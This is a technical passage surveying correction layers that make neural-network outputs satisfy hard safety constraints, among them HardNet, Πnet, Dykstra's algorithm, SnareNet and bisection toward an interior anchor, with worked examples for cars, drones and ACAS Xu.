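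The controllers with the layer also learned faster, and on the spaceship tasks they were the only ones that learned at all. This is partly because the spaceship earned a reward only at the target and went back to the start whenever it touched a wall, so a controller without the layer seldom got far enough to learn anything. The benefit might be smaller in a task where a violation doesn't end the episode.

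The count of zero violations also leaves out the random episodes used to train the model, some of which could end in violations. Dalal and colleagues point out that real machines often have a cautious backup controller that takes over near the limits. An engineer would need one to collect this data safely.

The layer did less well in a later comparison. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, tested it on six other tasks, including a quadrotor, a robot arm and a simulated car. With the layer, trained controllers still broke a constraint on 2.6% to 18.8% of time steps. The layer cut the rate from 95.3% to 12.7% on a task with a speed limit, but only from 5.4% to 5.2% on a navigation task. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the linear model and the layer's one-step lookahead.

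Their test put the linear model at a disadvantage because the safety signal was 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other. Dalal and colleagues designed the layer for physical quantities, such as distance, that change gradually as danger approaches. A signal that stays at 0 until a collision provides much less information for training the model.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a method that adds a penalty during training and then corrects each action using a prediction of long-term violations. On the speed limit task, the violation rate was 38.9% with the correction alone, 5.1% with the penalty alone and 0.6% with both. Their correction takes a limited number of small steps, so it works best when training has already brought the action close to the safe region.

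### When two constraints are active

The assumption of a single active constraint fails even in simple cases. Suppose an action has two parts with limits u₁ ≤ 1 and u₂ ≤ 1, and the controller proposes (3, 2). The multipliers are 2 and 1, so the 2018 formula corrects only the first part and returns (1, 2), which still breaks the second limit. The nearest safe action is (1, 1), where both constraints are active.

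Dalal and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for an object that moves among obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is closest. Corners caused no trouble in their tasks. For other systems, they suggest trying every combination of constraints that could be active, which is practical if only a few can be active at once. Another option is to merge two signals into one, such as the distance to the nearer of two walls, which gave similar results on their simplest task.

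The formula can also fail when only one constraint is active, because the multipliers depend on the units. Take the limits u₁ ≤ 1 and 0.1u₁ ≤ 0.2, the second of which is equivalent to u₁ ≤ 2. If the proposal is u₁ = 3, the right correction is u₁ = 1, where only the first constraint is active. But the multipliers are 2 and 10, so the formula uses the second constraint and returns u₁ = 2, which is unsafe.

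The remedy is to choose the constraint whose boundary is farthest away, by dividing the excess by ‖gᵢ‖ instead of its square. The safe region lies inside every half-space, so it is at least as far away as the farthest one. The signals in the 2018 tasks were all distances from walls in the same units, which may be why the problem didn't show up.

### Several constraints in one step

HardNet, the method by Min and Azizan, corrects several linear constraints with a single formula. The constraints form the rows of a matrix A, so that together they read Ay ≤ b, and the corrected output is

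P(y) = y − A⁺[Ay − b]₊, where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

The bracket lists the excess for each violated constraint and zero for each satisfied one. The matrix A⁺, called the pseudoinverse, turns this list into a change in the output that removes exactly those excesses. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix,

A P(y) = Ay − [Ay − b]₊.

Every violated constraint therefore ends up at its limit, and every satisfied constraint keeps its value. In the example with two limits, (3, 2) exceeds them by 2 and 1, so it becomes (1, 1), as it should. A similar term handles lower limits, and setting the upper and lower limits equal gives an equality constraint. Both A and b can change with the input.

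The formula requires AAᵀ to have an inverse, so no row of A can be a weighted sum of the others, and there can't be more rows than outputs. Each row can have both an upper and a lower limit, so a car with two outputs can have up to four inequalities. But it can't have limits on speed, turning and rollover all at once, because these need three rows.

Newer methods avoid this restriction. *CAffNet* adds a trainable layer that accepts any number of linear constraints. *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* blends the output of an accurate network with that of a second network, which always gives safe outputs.

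HardNet also does not always return the nearest safe point. Take the rollover limit y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 4 and the raw output (3, 3), which projection moves to (2, 1). Now add a second limit on how sharply the car turns, y₁ ≤ 3.5. Both the raw output and (2, 1) satisfy it, so (2, 1) is still the nearest safe point. HardNet, however, keeps y₁ at 3 and brakes, lowering y₂ until the rollover limit holds, which gives (3, 0.5). Min and Azizan call this a parallel projection because the output moves parallel to the boundary of every satisfied constraint, so fixing one constraint never breaks another.

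The difference is small here, but it can be very large when two boundaries are almost parallel. Suppose the turning limit were y₁ + 1.9y₂ ≤ 100, which the raw output is far from violating. HardNet has to keep y₁ + 1.9y₂ at its old value of 8.7 while lowering y₁ + 2y₂ to 4, which is possible only at (98, −47). This point satisfies both constraints but would be absurd as a command to a car. The correction is also sensitive to noise, since raising the raw speed by 0.1 moves the corrected output by more than 4. Projection onto the nearest point of a fixed convex region can't amplify a change in this way. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore leave out constraints that can never matter and check for rows that are nearly parallel.

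### HardNet's results

Min and Azizan prove that the layer doesn't limit which safe functions a network can approximate, and they tested it on three problems. In the first, networks learned a function on the interval from −2 to 2 from training points near the middle. HardNet's mean squared error over the whole interval was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for one with a penalty.

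Much of this improvement comes from how informative the constraints were. At x = −2 the lower limit is 5, which is the true value, and at x = 2 the upper limit is −1.5, close to the true value of −2. When the training points covered the whole interval, HardNet had an error of 0.06 and the plain network 0.04, though the plain network still broke the constraints by up to 0.73. In this setting, the layer made the outputs safe but not more accurate. The network had only one output and one constraint at each input, so this problem doesn't test the formula for several constraints.

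The second problem required the network to solve optimisations with 100 variables, 50 equality constraints and 50 inequality constraints, the most constraints that the formula allows for 100 outputs. HardNet satisfied all the constraints and reached an average objective of −14.10, where lower is better. A conventional solver reached −14.28 but took 1,182 milliseconds, compared with 6.7 for HardNet. The network with a penalty satisfied the inequalities but none of the 50 equalities.

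The third problem was the unicycle that had to pass two obstacles. A rule about position doesn't directly constrain the controller's outputs, which are accelerations. Min and Azizan connect the two with a control barrier function, h, which is positive at states a safe distance from an obstacle and zero at the limit. The constraint is

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The unicycle can approach the obstacle, but h must fall more and more slowly as it gets close to zero, so it never becomes negative. The rate dh/dt is linear in the accelerations, so each obstacle gives one linear constraint on the output.

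HardNet broke neither constraint, and its trajectories had an average cost of 518.85, about 8% higher than the 480.10 of the network with a penalty. Obeying a hard constraint can therefore raise the trajectory cost, even though, as Grontas and colleagues rightly say, it removes the trade-off from training. The penalty network did not necessarily hit anything, because the constraints are stricter than a rule against contact. It appears to avoid both obstacles in the trajectories that Min and Azizan plot.

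They also tested a standard method that takes a fixed controller, designed without regard to the obstacles, and replaces each of its actions with the nearest safe one. This was equally safe, but its cost was 948.32. The correction only acts when the controller comes too close to an obstacle, whereas a network trained with the layer in place can learn to plan a better route. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from training with the layer, because they didn't test a network that received the layer only after training.

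### Correcting the order of scores

When a network chooses among options, often only the order of its scores matters. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) designed a correction layer for this case in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*. They argue that retraining takes too much computation for large networks and may never produce a safe one. They add that stopping with an error message is unacceptable when the network is guiding an unmanned aircraft.

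A safe-ordering constraint is a rule that pairs a condition on the input with a requirement on the order of the scores. The requirement is made up of comparisons between scores, joined by "and" and "or". Nine of the ten standard safety rules for ACAS Xu have this form. The tenth limits the value of a score.

For each input, the layer finds the rules that apply and checks whether the scores already satisfy them. If they do, it returns the scores unchanged. Otherwise, it rewrites the requirements as a list of alternatives, each a set of comparisons that must all hold. It first tries the alternatives that allow the network's top choice to stay on top.

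The layer treats each alternative as a graph, with an arrow from one class to another if the first must score higher. If the arrows form a loop, no order can satisfy them, and the layer tries the next alternative. Otherwise, it sorts the classes into an order that follows all the arrows and assigns them the original scores from highest to lowest. If every alternative has a loop, the rules contradict one another at that input and the layer returns no answer.

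Leino and colleagues give an example with the scores 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, where the first score is for "clear of conflict" and the highest score wins. The rule is that clear of conflict must not score lowest. If the layer satisfies the rule by making clear of conflict score higher than the third advisory, it can return 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500. These are the same five numbers in a different order, and the second advisory still wins. Projection would change only two scores, raising the 100 and lowering the 140 until they meet at 120.

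The two kinds of correction can also produce different winners. Suppose classes A, B and C score 10, 9 and 0, and the rule requires B to beat A or C to beat B. Projection makes the smaller change and puts B just ahead of A. The layer swaps B and C instead, so A still wins. The layer keeps the original winner whenever the rules allow, which is the basis of a guarantee about accuracy.

The layer guarantees the order of the scores in each output, but not in an average of several outputs. This matters for ACAS Xu because its sensors are imperfect, so the system weights the scores for each state the aircraft might be in by the probability of that state and adds them up. The sum can rank "clear of conflict" lowest even if no single state's scores do, just as the output halfway between two corrected targets could.

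On ACAS Xu, the layer made all 36 unsafe networks safe, as its construction guarantees. The corrected networks chose the same advisory as the originals on every test input, while networks trained with ART matched the originals on 94.4%. However, no rule required a different advisory on any test input. The layer added 0.26 milliseconds per input, which made predictions take up to eight times as long.

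The second test used a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The test had 500 rules, each requiring the same answer throughout a small region around a particular input. ART could guarantee 481 of the rules, and the layer could guarantee all 500. But the required answer is whatever the network gives at the central input, so if that answer is wrong, the layer enforces the mistake throughout the region.

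The third test shows how well the method scales. It used CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes that form 20 groups of five. Leino and colleagues required the five classes with the highest scores to belong to the same group. An ordinary network broke this rule on about 98% of inputs, so retraining would have had to change its outputs on almost all of them. The layer removed every violation without changing the highest-scoring class for any input. It added 0.77 milliseconds to the running time of a network with about 1 million parameters and 0.82 milliseconds to that of one with about 24 million.

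The rule can still make the rest of the ranking worse. If the network's first choice is in the wrong group, the layer moves all five classes of that group to the top. The correct class then drops to sixth place or lower, even if the network had ranked it second.

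## Correcting outputs when the region has many or curved boundaries

The formula for one half-space and HardNet's formula for several don't work for many ordinary machines. Limits on a car's turning, speed and rollover are already too many for HardNet's formula, and a limit on tyre grip has a curved boundary. In such cases, there is usually no formula for the nearest safe point. A program has to approach that point through a series of easier calculations, and the output may still be slightly unsafe when the program stops.

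### Alternating projections and Dykstra's algorithm

Projecting onto each half-space separately is easy, even when projecting onto the region where they overlap is hard. Alternating projections, a method that goes back to John von Neumann, projects onto each constraint in turn and repeats the cycle until the point satisfies them all.

Projecting onto one constraint at a time can give a safe output that is not the nearest one. For example, the raw output (3, 3) violates both the rollover limit y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 4 and an added turning limit y₁ ≤ 1. Projecting it onto the rollover limit gives (2, 1), and projecting that point onto the turning limit gives (1, 1). This output is safe, but it is 2.83 away from the raw output, while the safe output (1, 1.5) is only 2.5 away. The result also depends on the order of the constraints. Projecting onto the turning limit first gives (1, 3), and then projecting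 onto the rollover limit gives (0.4, 1.8).

The method slows the car more than necessary. The first step slows it enough for a turn of 2, but the second step reduces the turn to 1, and no step restores the speed.

Dykstra's algorithm fixes this by remembering the last correction it made for each constraint and adding it back before projecting onto that constraint again. Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks*, give the version for two constraints. With x as the current point, and p and q as the remembered corrections, each round computes

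w = P₁(x + p), then p becomes x + p − w;

x = P₂(w + q), then q becomes w + q − x.

Both p and q start at zero, so the first round ends at (1, 1) as before, with p = (1, 2) and q = (1, 0). The second round adds p to get (2, 3) and projects this onto the rollover limit, which gives (1.2, 1.4). It then adds q to get (2.2, 1.4) and projects this onto the turning limit, which gives (1, 1.4). The next two rounds end at (1, 1.48) and (1, 1.496). The error shrinks by a factor of five each round, and the limit is (1, 1.5), the nearest safe point. The algorithm always converges to the nearest safe point if the sets are closed and convex and share a point.

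When there are many constraints, a program can project onto each one in parallel and average the results, which suits graphics processors (GPUs). This method is slow when each constraint involves only a few outputs. If only one of 1,000 constraints would change a given output, averaging moves that output a thousandth as far as projecting onto that constraint alone would.

Rashwan and colleagues use a variant that averages each output only over the constraints that involve it. They prove that it converges to the point that minimises a weighted distance, rather than to the ordinary nearest point. Each output's weight is the number of constraints that involve it. To recover the ordinary projection, they divide each output by the square root of its weight beforehand and multiply by the same factor afterwards.

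ProjNet applies this projection to graph neural networks, which work on data made of nodes and links, such as a set of radio transmitters that interfere with one another. The projection was up to about 100 times as fast as Gurobi, a commercial solver, when the raw output was close to the safe region and the tolerance was loose. Much of that advantage disappeared when the output was farther away or the tolerance was tighter.

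Training the network with a penalty on the distance to the region can make its outputs start closer, but this lowers quality. On linear programs, the average objective fell from 99.7% of the best possible value to 96.3% as the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 1. On a task that set the power of radio transmitters, the score fell from 3.01 to 1.79, not far above the 1.59 of a randomly chosen safe answer.

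### Πnet: two easy projections

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2026), the published version of their *Pinet* paper, describes a projection layer that reduces any number of linear constraints to two sets. The layer adds a variable for each inequality, equal to the quantity that the inequality limits. For a car with limits on rollover, turning and speed, the added variables are y₁ + 2y₂, y₁ and y₂.

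The points that satisfy the equations defining the extra numbers, along with any equality constraints, form a flat set A, and a single matrix formula projects onto it. The limits on the extra numbers form a box K, and projecting onto it only requires clipping each number to its limits. An output is safe if, together with its extra numbers, it lies in both sets.

To find the nearest such point, the layer uses the Douglas–Rachford algorithm. It keeps a working point s and repeats three steps:

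1. Project s onto A to get z.
2. Reflect s through z to get 2z − s. Replace the output part of this point, v, by (v + 2σy)/(1 + 2σ), a weighted average with the raw output y. Then clip the point to the box K to get t.
3. Add ω(t − z) to s.

The settings σ and ω affect how fast the algorithm converges. When z and t are equal, that point is in both sets and s stops changing.

Suppose the only output is a speed of 3 and the limit is 2. The working point is a pair, the speed and its copy. Set A requires the two to be equal, and the box keeps the copy at or below 2. With σ = ½ and ω = 1, starting from s = (3, 3), the speed in z is 3 in the first round, then 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125. The excess over the limit halves each round, so ten rounds after the first it is about 0.001, but it never reaches zero.

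The speed and its copy are equal in every round because z always lies in A. In general, Πnet's output satisfies the equality constraints exactly after any number of rounds, but it may still break the inequalities by a small amount. Grontas and colleagues prove that the output converges to the true projection if some point satisfies the constraints with room to spare.

### Differentiating through the solution

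To train the network, a program has to know how the corrected output changes when the raw output does. It could trace the derivative back through every round, but it would then have to store all of them in memory. Πnet instead uses the fact that, once the algorithm has converged, another round changes nothing. If Φ stands for one full round, the final working point satisfies s = Φ(s, y). Differentiating both sides, as the implicit function theorem allows, gives

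ds/dy = (I − ∂Φ/∂s)⁻¹ ∂Φ/∂y.

This needs only the final point. The layer solves the linear system with an iterative method, and each iteration takes about as much computation as one round of the projection.

In the speed example, s ends at (3, 1). If the raw speed rises to 3.1, s ends at (3.1, 0.9) and the corrected speed is still 2. The derivative of the corrected speed with respect to the raw speed is therefore zero, as expected for a speed held at its limit. In practice, the derivative is approximate because the layer stops before s has fully settled. The matrix may also not have an inverse.

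### Speed and solution quality

Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on optimisation problems with linear constraints. The smaller problems had 100 outputs, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, and the larger ones had ten times as many of each. They compared Πnet with conventional solvers, with a general-purpose optimisation layer from the JAXopt library, and with DC3, a learned method from 2021. DC3 predicts some of the outputs, solves the equalities for the rest, and then reduces the inequality violations by gradient descent. The table gives median times.

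| Problem | Solver | JAXopt | DC3 | Πnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 outputs, convex objective | 1.9 ms | 14.2 ms | 3.3 ms | 5.5 ms |
| 100 outputs, non-convex objective | 33 ms | 13.4 ms | 1.9 ms | 5.6 ms |
| 1,000 outputs, non-convex objective | 10.2 s | 58 ms | 1.6 ms | 6.3 ms |
| The same, 1,024 problems at once | about 3 hours | 19.4 s | 25 ms | 280 ms |

The solver is the best choice for a single small convex problem because it is faster than Πnet. It takes 0.6 milliseconds when it can reuse work from earlier problems of the same form. Πnet is better for large problems, non-convex objectives and big batches.

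DC3 was faster still, but its answers were much worse, and on the larger problems its constraint violations were too big for practical use. Πnet found acceptable answers to the vast majority of problems, meaning that the objective was within 5% of the solver's and no violation exceeded 0.001. In a separate comparison on the smaller non-convex problems, Πnet's average objective was 0.35% worse than the solver's after four seconds of training on a GPU. An older optimisation layer, cvxpylayers, reached 0.36% after about ten minutes.

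The researchers also planned the paths of several vehicles at once, in one case over 750 time steps with about 9,000 variables and constraints. The layer enforced each vehicle's limits on position, speed and acceleration. It did not enforce collision avoidance between vehicles, because that would make the safe region non-convex and Πnet needs a convex one.

Later tests were less favourable to Πnet. Zhu, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Convex-SKM-Net*, compared it with their own method on flight plans for a simulated quadrotor drone. Of the numbers of rounds they tried, 400 was the smallest that brought every plan within a tolerance of 0.001. With 400 rounds, Πnet took 76 to 304 milliseconds per plan, depending on the plan's length, while the solver MOSEK took 5 to 20 and their own method 0.9 to 3.1. The objective values of Πnet's plans were on average within 0.6% of the best possible.

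This comparison somewhat disadvantages Πnet, which had to run all 400 rounds on every plan, whereas the rival method could stop as soon as a plan was within the tolerance. The timings are also for one plan at a time, so Πnet doesn't benefit from batching, but a controller on a single drone would need one plan at a time anyway. On a power-grid problem with 300 nodes, Πnet took about 21 seconds per case and brought 99.2% of the outputs within the tolerance, while MOSEK took 0.4 seconds.

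### Following a curved boundary with straight ones

Πnet can handle some curved constraints, such as balls and cones, because there are simple formulas for projecting onto those shapes. For other curved constraints, the usual approach is linearisation, which replaces the boundary near the current output with a flat one of the same slope, projects onto that, and repeats.

For example, a tyre has limited grip to share between braking and cornering, so the two accelerations might have to satisfy y₁² + y₂² ≤ 4, a disc of radius 2. At the raw output (3, 0), the left side exceeds the limit by 5 and increases at a rate of 6 per unit of y₁. The linearised step is therefore 5/6, which gives (2.167, 0). The next two steps give (2.0064, 0) and (2.00001, 0). Convergence is very fast, but all of these points are still slightly outside the disc.

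Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025), in *ENFORCE*, built a layer from such steps for equality constraints. Let c(y) list the amounts by which the output misses each equality, and let J be the Jacobian, a matrix whose rows give the slopes of the constraints. Each step is

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹c(y),

which is HardNet's formula with the slopes in place of a fixed matrix. The layer repeats the step until the violation is below a chosen tolerance, so a more accurate network needs fewer steps.

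In Lastrucci and Schweidtmann's test, two outputs had to satisfy a curved equation that also involved the input. As a percentage of the largest value in the data, the worst violation was 17% for a plain network, 8% for one with a penalty, and less than 0.0001% with the layer. The layer added 6 milliseconds to the time for 1,000 outputs on a laptop processor. The computation in each step grows with the cube of the number of constraints, and they consider the method too slow for more than about 1,000 constraints. They suggest that the theory of sequential quadratic programming, a standard optimisation method with similar steps, could be used to show when the loop converges.

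Linearisation is best justified when the region is convex. A flat boundary that touches a convex region has the whole region on one side, so the linearised half-space never excludes a safe output. Projecting the raw output onto this half-space brings it closer to every safe point. Zhu and colleagues base their method on this property. In each round, the method linearises the constraints, selects a group of the most violated ones and finds a small step that reduces those violations together.

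They prove that the output converges to a safe point. If some point satisfies every constraint with some margin and the slopes are bounded, the distance to the safe region also shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round. All their test outputs on the drone and six power-grid problems met the tolerance of 0.001. The network can also learn which outputs to change more readily. On a task with linear constraints, this reduced the average gap from the best objective by 22.4% compared with using ordinary distance.

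### Obstacles and damped steps

Safe regions outside an obstacle are not convex, and linearised steps can go badly wrong there. Suppose a vehicle must stay outside a round obstacle of radius 2, so that y₁² + y₂² ≥ 4. From a planned position 1 unit from the centre, the step ends 2.5 units from the centre, which is safe but further out than necessary. From 0.1 units, it ends 20.05 units out, because the slope of y₁² + y₂² is almost zero near the centre and the linearised boundary is therefore very far away.

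Goertzen and colleagues limit the step in HardNet++ by adding a damping term, ε:

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r(y),

where r(y) lists the violations and has a zero for each satisfied constraint. With ε = 0.3, the step from 0.1 units ends at 2.45 instead of 20.05. Damping also ensures that the inverse exists, so the method can take more constraints than there are outputs.

It also solves a problem caused by HardNet keeping every satisfied constraint at its current value. *SnareNet* (Chu, Boukas and Udell, 2026) uses two overlapping discs to show why this can fail for curved constraints. The discs have a radius of 1.5 and centres at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a safe output must lie in both. The raw output (−1, 0) is at the centre of the left disc and outside the right one. Every other point is farther from the left centre, so the output cannot move into the right disc without changing the value of the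 left constraint.

SnareNet is designed to keep that value only approximately, and it updates the value after every step. With very little damping, its first three steps lead to (−0.563, 0), (−0.506, 0) and (−0.5006, 0), which approach the nearest safe point, (−0.5, 0).

Chu and colleagues write their step as (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ times the violations. The HardNet++ step is written differently but is equal to this one when λ = ε, so a convergence proof for one also applies to the other.

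Goertzen and colleagues provide such a proof. Let V be half the sum of the squared violations. They show that V shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, and so tends to zero, under four conditions:

- a safe output exists;
- the constraints have bounded slopes;
- the slope of V changes at a rate of at most L, and ε is greater than L/2;
- the slope of V is never too small at an unsafe output, or more exactly, ½‖∇V‖² ≥ μV for some positive μ.

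An obstacle violates the last condition. At its centre every direction is equally good, so the slope is zero and the method doesn't move. Close to the centre the slope is small, so no single μ works for the whole obstacle. The proof can still apply to outputs that start near the edge.

The experiment in the same paper falls outside the theorem for another reason. The task was to plan ten steps for a unicycle that had to avoid an elliptical obstacle, with 50 outputs and 80 constraints. Most of the planned headings appear in two of the equations of motion, with coefficients of 1 and −1, which alone makes L at least 2. The theorem then requires ε to be above 1, but the experiment used 0.3.

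Even so, the method's plans were close to optimal. Their objective values averaged 1.4% above the minimum, compared with 13.6% for DC3 and 24.8% for a penalty method. But after 500 steps the plans still violated the constraints, by up to 0.058 for the equations of motion and 0.006 for the obstacle constraint. DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly but violated the obstacle constraint by up to 0.066.

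### A region that shrinks during training

An untrained network produces outputs far from the safe region, and large corrections at this stage can lead to a worse network in the end. Min and Azizan therefore switched HardNet's layer off for the first part of training and used a penalty instead. SnareNet keeps its layer on but loosens the constraints. Every limit gets some slack, initially enough that the untrained network's outputs are acceptable. The slack then falls steadily to zero, at epoch 500 in the main experiments, and the network trains on the true limits from then on. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

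Chu and colleagues tested SnareNet on problems with 100 outputs, 50 linear equalities and up to 100 curved inequalities. It met a tolerance of 0.0001 on every test problem, while DC3 did so on about 80%. In the main comparisons, SnareNet's gap from the best objective was at least ten times smaller than those of the earlier learned methods.

In *Only Project Once*, Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge (2026) compared several methods, including their own, on six artificial problems. SnareNet satisfied the constraints on all six but often had a worse objective than the other methods. ENFORCE had the best objectives among the existing methods, but it could not run on one problem, which had more equations than outputs, so JJᵀ had no inverse. Damping allows SnareNet to handle that case.

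SnareNet did much worse on the power grids that Zhu and colleagues used. On grids with 118 nodes, it brought 88% of the outputs within the tolerance on one type of problem and only 26% on another, where it took about a minute per case. The network in these tests had been trained without SnareNet, so the shrinking region could not help.

### Approaching the boundary from inside

In the examples of Πnet and linearisation on convex regions, the output approaches the boundary from the unsafe side. The layer in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, from November 2026, instead starts at the centre of the safe region and moves towards the raw output. It never leaves the region, so it can stop at any time and still return a safe output.

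The safe region has to be an ellipsoid, which one can write as g(u) ≤ 1 with g(u) = (u − v)ᵀM(u − v). Here v is the centre and the matrix M sets the shape. The layer consists of a fixed number of blocks, and each block takes one gradient step to reduce

½‖u − y‖² + (m/k)g(u)ᵏ.

The first term pulls u towards the raw output y, and the second pushes it away from the boundary. The exponent k is 1 in the first block and increases by 1 with each later block. Since g(u) is below 1 inside the ellipsoid, a high power of it is close to zero except near the boundary. The push therefore interferes less with the search for the nearest point in each later block.

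Every block gives a safe output if the push is strong enough and the steps are short enough. With λ₋ and λ₊ as the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M, it is sufficient to set

m = [√g(y) − 1]₊/(2λ₋) and a step size of 1/(1 + (4k − 2)mλ₊).

If the raw output is already safe, m is zero, the step size is 1, and the first block returns the output unchanged.

For the tyre's disc of radius 2 and the raw output (3, 0), the formulas give m = 1 and a step size of 2/3. The first block moves from the centre straight to (2, 0), the exact projection. Squashing the disc to half its height leaves the nearest safe point at (2, 0) but shortens the steps. The first three blocks then reach (1, 0), (1.27, 0) and (1.42, 0), and the tenth reaches only (1.80, 0).

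The output converges to the exact projection as the number of blocks grows, but this can be very slow. In this example, halving the proven bound on the distance to the projection takes about 16 times as many blocks. Convergence is slower for longer, thinner ellipsoids and for raw outputs further outside the region. When convergence is slow, a fixed number of blocks gives a correction that is safe but larger than necessary.

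The layer worked well on a simulated drone because the trained network's unsafe commands were typically only about 2% beyond the boundary. Going from one block to ten reduced the average distance to the exact projection from 1.4 to 0.1 m/s². The network and the layer together took 22 microseconds per command. For raw commands 50% beyond the boundary, the error was still shrinking slowly after 100 blocks.

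The method's main restriction is that it does not yet work with regions defined by several overlapping ellipsoids. For a single ellipsoid, radial methods, which move the output along a line towards an interior point, can also give a safe output immediately, though usually not the nearest one.

### Comparison

The times below come from different problems and computers, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

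| Method | Constraints | Cost per call | Violation left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProjNet's version of Dykstra's algorithm | Linear | Many cheap rounds, more if the output starts far away | Up to a chosen tolerance |
| Πnet | Convex | 5.5–6.3 ms for up to 1,000 outputs; 76–304 ms for drone plans | None for equalities; usually below 0.001 for inequalities |
| Convex-SKM-Net | Convex | 0.9–3.1 ms for drone plans; up to 0.33 s for power grids | Below 0.001 in all tests |
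| ENFORCE | Smooth equalities, fewer than the outputs | 6 ms for 1,000 outputs with one constraint | Below 0.000001 on average |
| HardNet++ | Smooth equalities and inequalities | 500 steps, each with a linear system to solve | Up to 0.058 |
| SnareNet | Smooth equalities and inequalities | 59–176 ms for drone plans; up to a minute for power grids | Below 0.0001 in the original tests; above 0.001 for up to 74% of power-grid outputs |
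| Polynomial layer | One ellipsoid | 22 µs with ten blocks, including the network | None, with any number of blocks |

A method that sometimes fails to converge can still be useful, because a program can measure how much an output violates a known constraint before anyone uses it. The layer by Zhu and colleagues returns the size of the violation with each output, along with a flag that shows whether the violation is within the tolerance. A controller could use the flag to decide when to call a slower solver or switch to a stored safe action.

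## The case for moving outputs into the interior

Projection leaves an output on the boundary of the safe region, where a numerical error can make it unsafe again. Projection can also be slow when there are many constraints. Some researchers therefore pull the unsafe output towards an anchor point strictly inside the region, accepting a safe point that is farther from the original output but easier to find.

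Konstantinov and Utkin (2023), in *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks*, prefer a function that can only return points inside the region to projection, because outputs on the boundary may complicate training. The numerical objection to projection is weaker, since a boundary method can be designed to err on the safe side. *SOC-Net* (2026), a correction layer for cone-shaped constraints, solves an equation by repeated approximation and turns any approximate solution into a safe point on the boundary, so stopping early makes the correction less accurate but never unsafe.

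### Bisecting towards an anchor point

The segment method draws a straight line from the anchor to the unsafe output and uses bisection to find where the line leaves the safe region. It first tests the midpoint of the line. If the midpoint is safe, the crossing lies in the half nearer the unsafe output. Otherwise, it lies in the half nearer the anchor. The method then tests the midpoint of the half that contains the crossing, and so on.

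Suppose the rollover limit is again y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 4, the raw output is (3, 3), and the anchor is (0, 0), a stationary car with its wheels straight. The midpoint (1.5, 1.5) is unsafe because y₁ + 2y₂ is 4.5 there. The next three points, (0.75, 0.75), (1.125, 1.125) and (1.3125, 1.3125), are safe, and the last has a value of 3.94. The line from the anchor to the raw output crosses the limit at about (1.33, 1.33).

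The point found by bisection is 2.36 from the raw output, only about 5% farther than the nearest safe point, (2, 1), which is 2.24 away. The two commands differ more than their distances do. Bisection cuts the turn and the speed by 56% each, whereas projection cuts the turn by a third and the speed by two thirds.

Each bisection step only tests whether one point is safe, so the method works with curved constraints and doesn't need their slopes. The program keeps the outermost safe point it has found, so it can stop at any time and still return a safe output. Ten steps locate where the line crosses the boundary to within 0.1% of the line's length. However, the result is then just inside the boundary, so bisection alone provides almost no margin.

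For linear constraints, a formula replaces the search. With u₀ as the anchor, the line reaches the boundary of constraint i at the fraction

(bᵢ − aᵢ·u₀) / (aᵢ·(y − u₀))

of the way from the anchor to the raw output y. The smallest positive fraction gives the crossing. In the example there is one constraint and the fraction is 4/9. The formula takes any number of constraints, and those that don't matter have no effect. The limit y₁ + 1.9y₂ ≤ 100, which made HardNet return (98, −47), gives a fraction of about 11.5. The line ends long before that, so the program ignores this limit.

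*Deep Learning the Efficient Frontier of Convex Vector Optimization Problems* (2022) used the same idea in a network's last step, which mixed the raw output with a fixed safe point in whatever proportion made the result safe.

### Why the anchor should be central

A badly placed anchor can make the detour much longer. Suppose the anchor in the example were (0, 1.9), which is safe but very close to the boundary. The line from there to (3, 3) leaves the safe region almost immediately, at about (0.12, 1.94). The output moves 3.07 instead of 2.24, and a car that should turn sharply goes almost straight.

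For a convex region, a short argument limits the damage. Suppose that every point within a distance r of the anchor is safe and that no safe point is farther than R from it. Let p be the nearest safe point to the raw output y, at a distance d. Now take the point on the line that is a fraction r/(r + d) of the way from the anchor to y. It is a weighted average of p and a point exactly r away from the anchor. Both are safe, so their average is safe too, and the crossing must be at least that far out. The whole line is at most R + d long, so the output moves no farther than

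d(R + d)/(r + d) ≤ (R/r)d.

The method's correction is therefore at most R/r times as long as the shortest correction. For the tyre's disc of radius 2, an anchor at the centre has R = r, so the method returns the nearest safe point. An anchor 0.2 from the edge has r = 0.2 and R = 3.8, so the limit rises to 19 times. A long, thin region has a high R/r wherever the anchor is.

### Predicting the anchor

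When the safe region changes with the input, each input may need a new anchor, and calculating one can be as hard as projecting. In *Efficient Bisection Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility*, Liang and Chen (2025) train a second network to predict the anchor. They call their method Bisection Projection, although it doesn't look for the nearest point. The second network learns to return central points, which the paper describes as having low eccentricity, so a prediction that is slightly off will still be inside the region.

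An earlier method made the centre easy to find by deforming the safe region into a ball. In *Homeomorphic Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility for Constrained Optimization*, Liang, Chen and Low (2024) trained a reversible network to do this, then bisected towards the ball's centre. Each step of the search had to run the network again. The method also can't handle a region with a hole, because no continuous, reversible deformation turns such a region into a ball.

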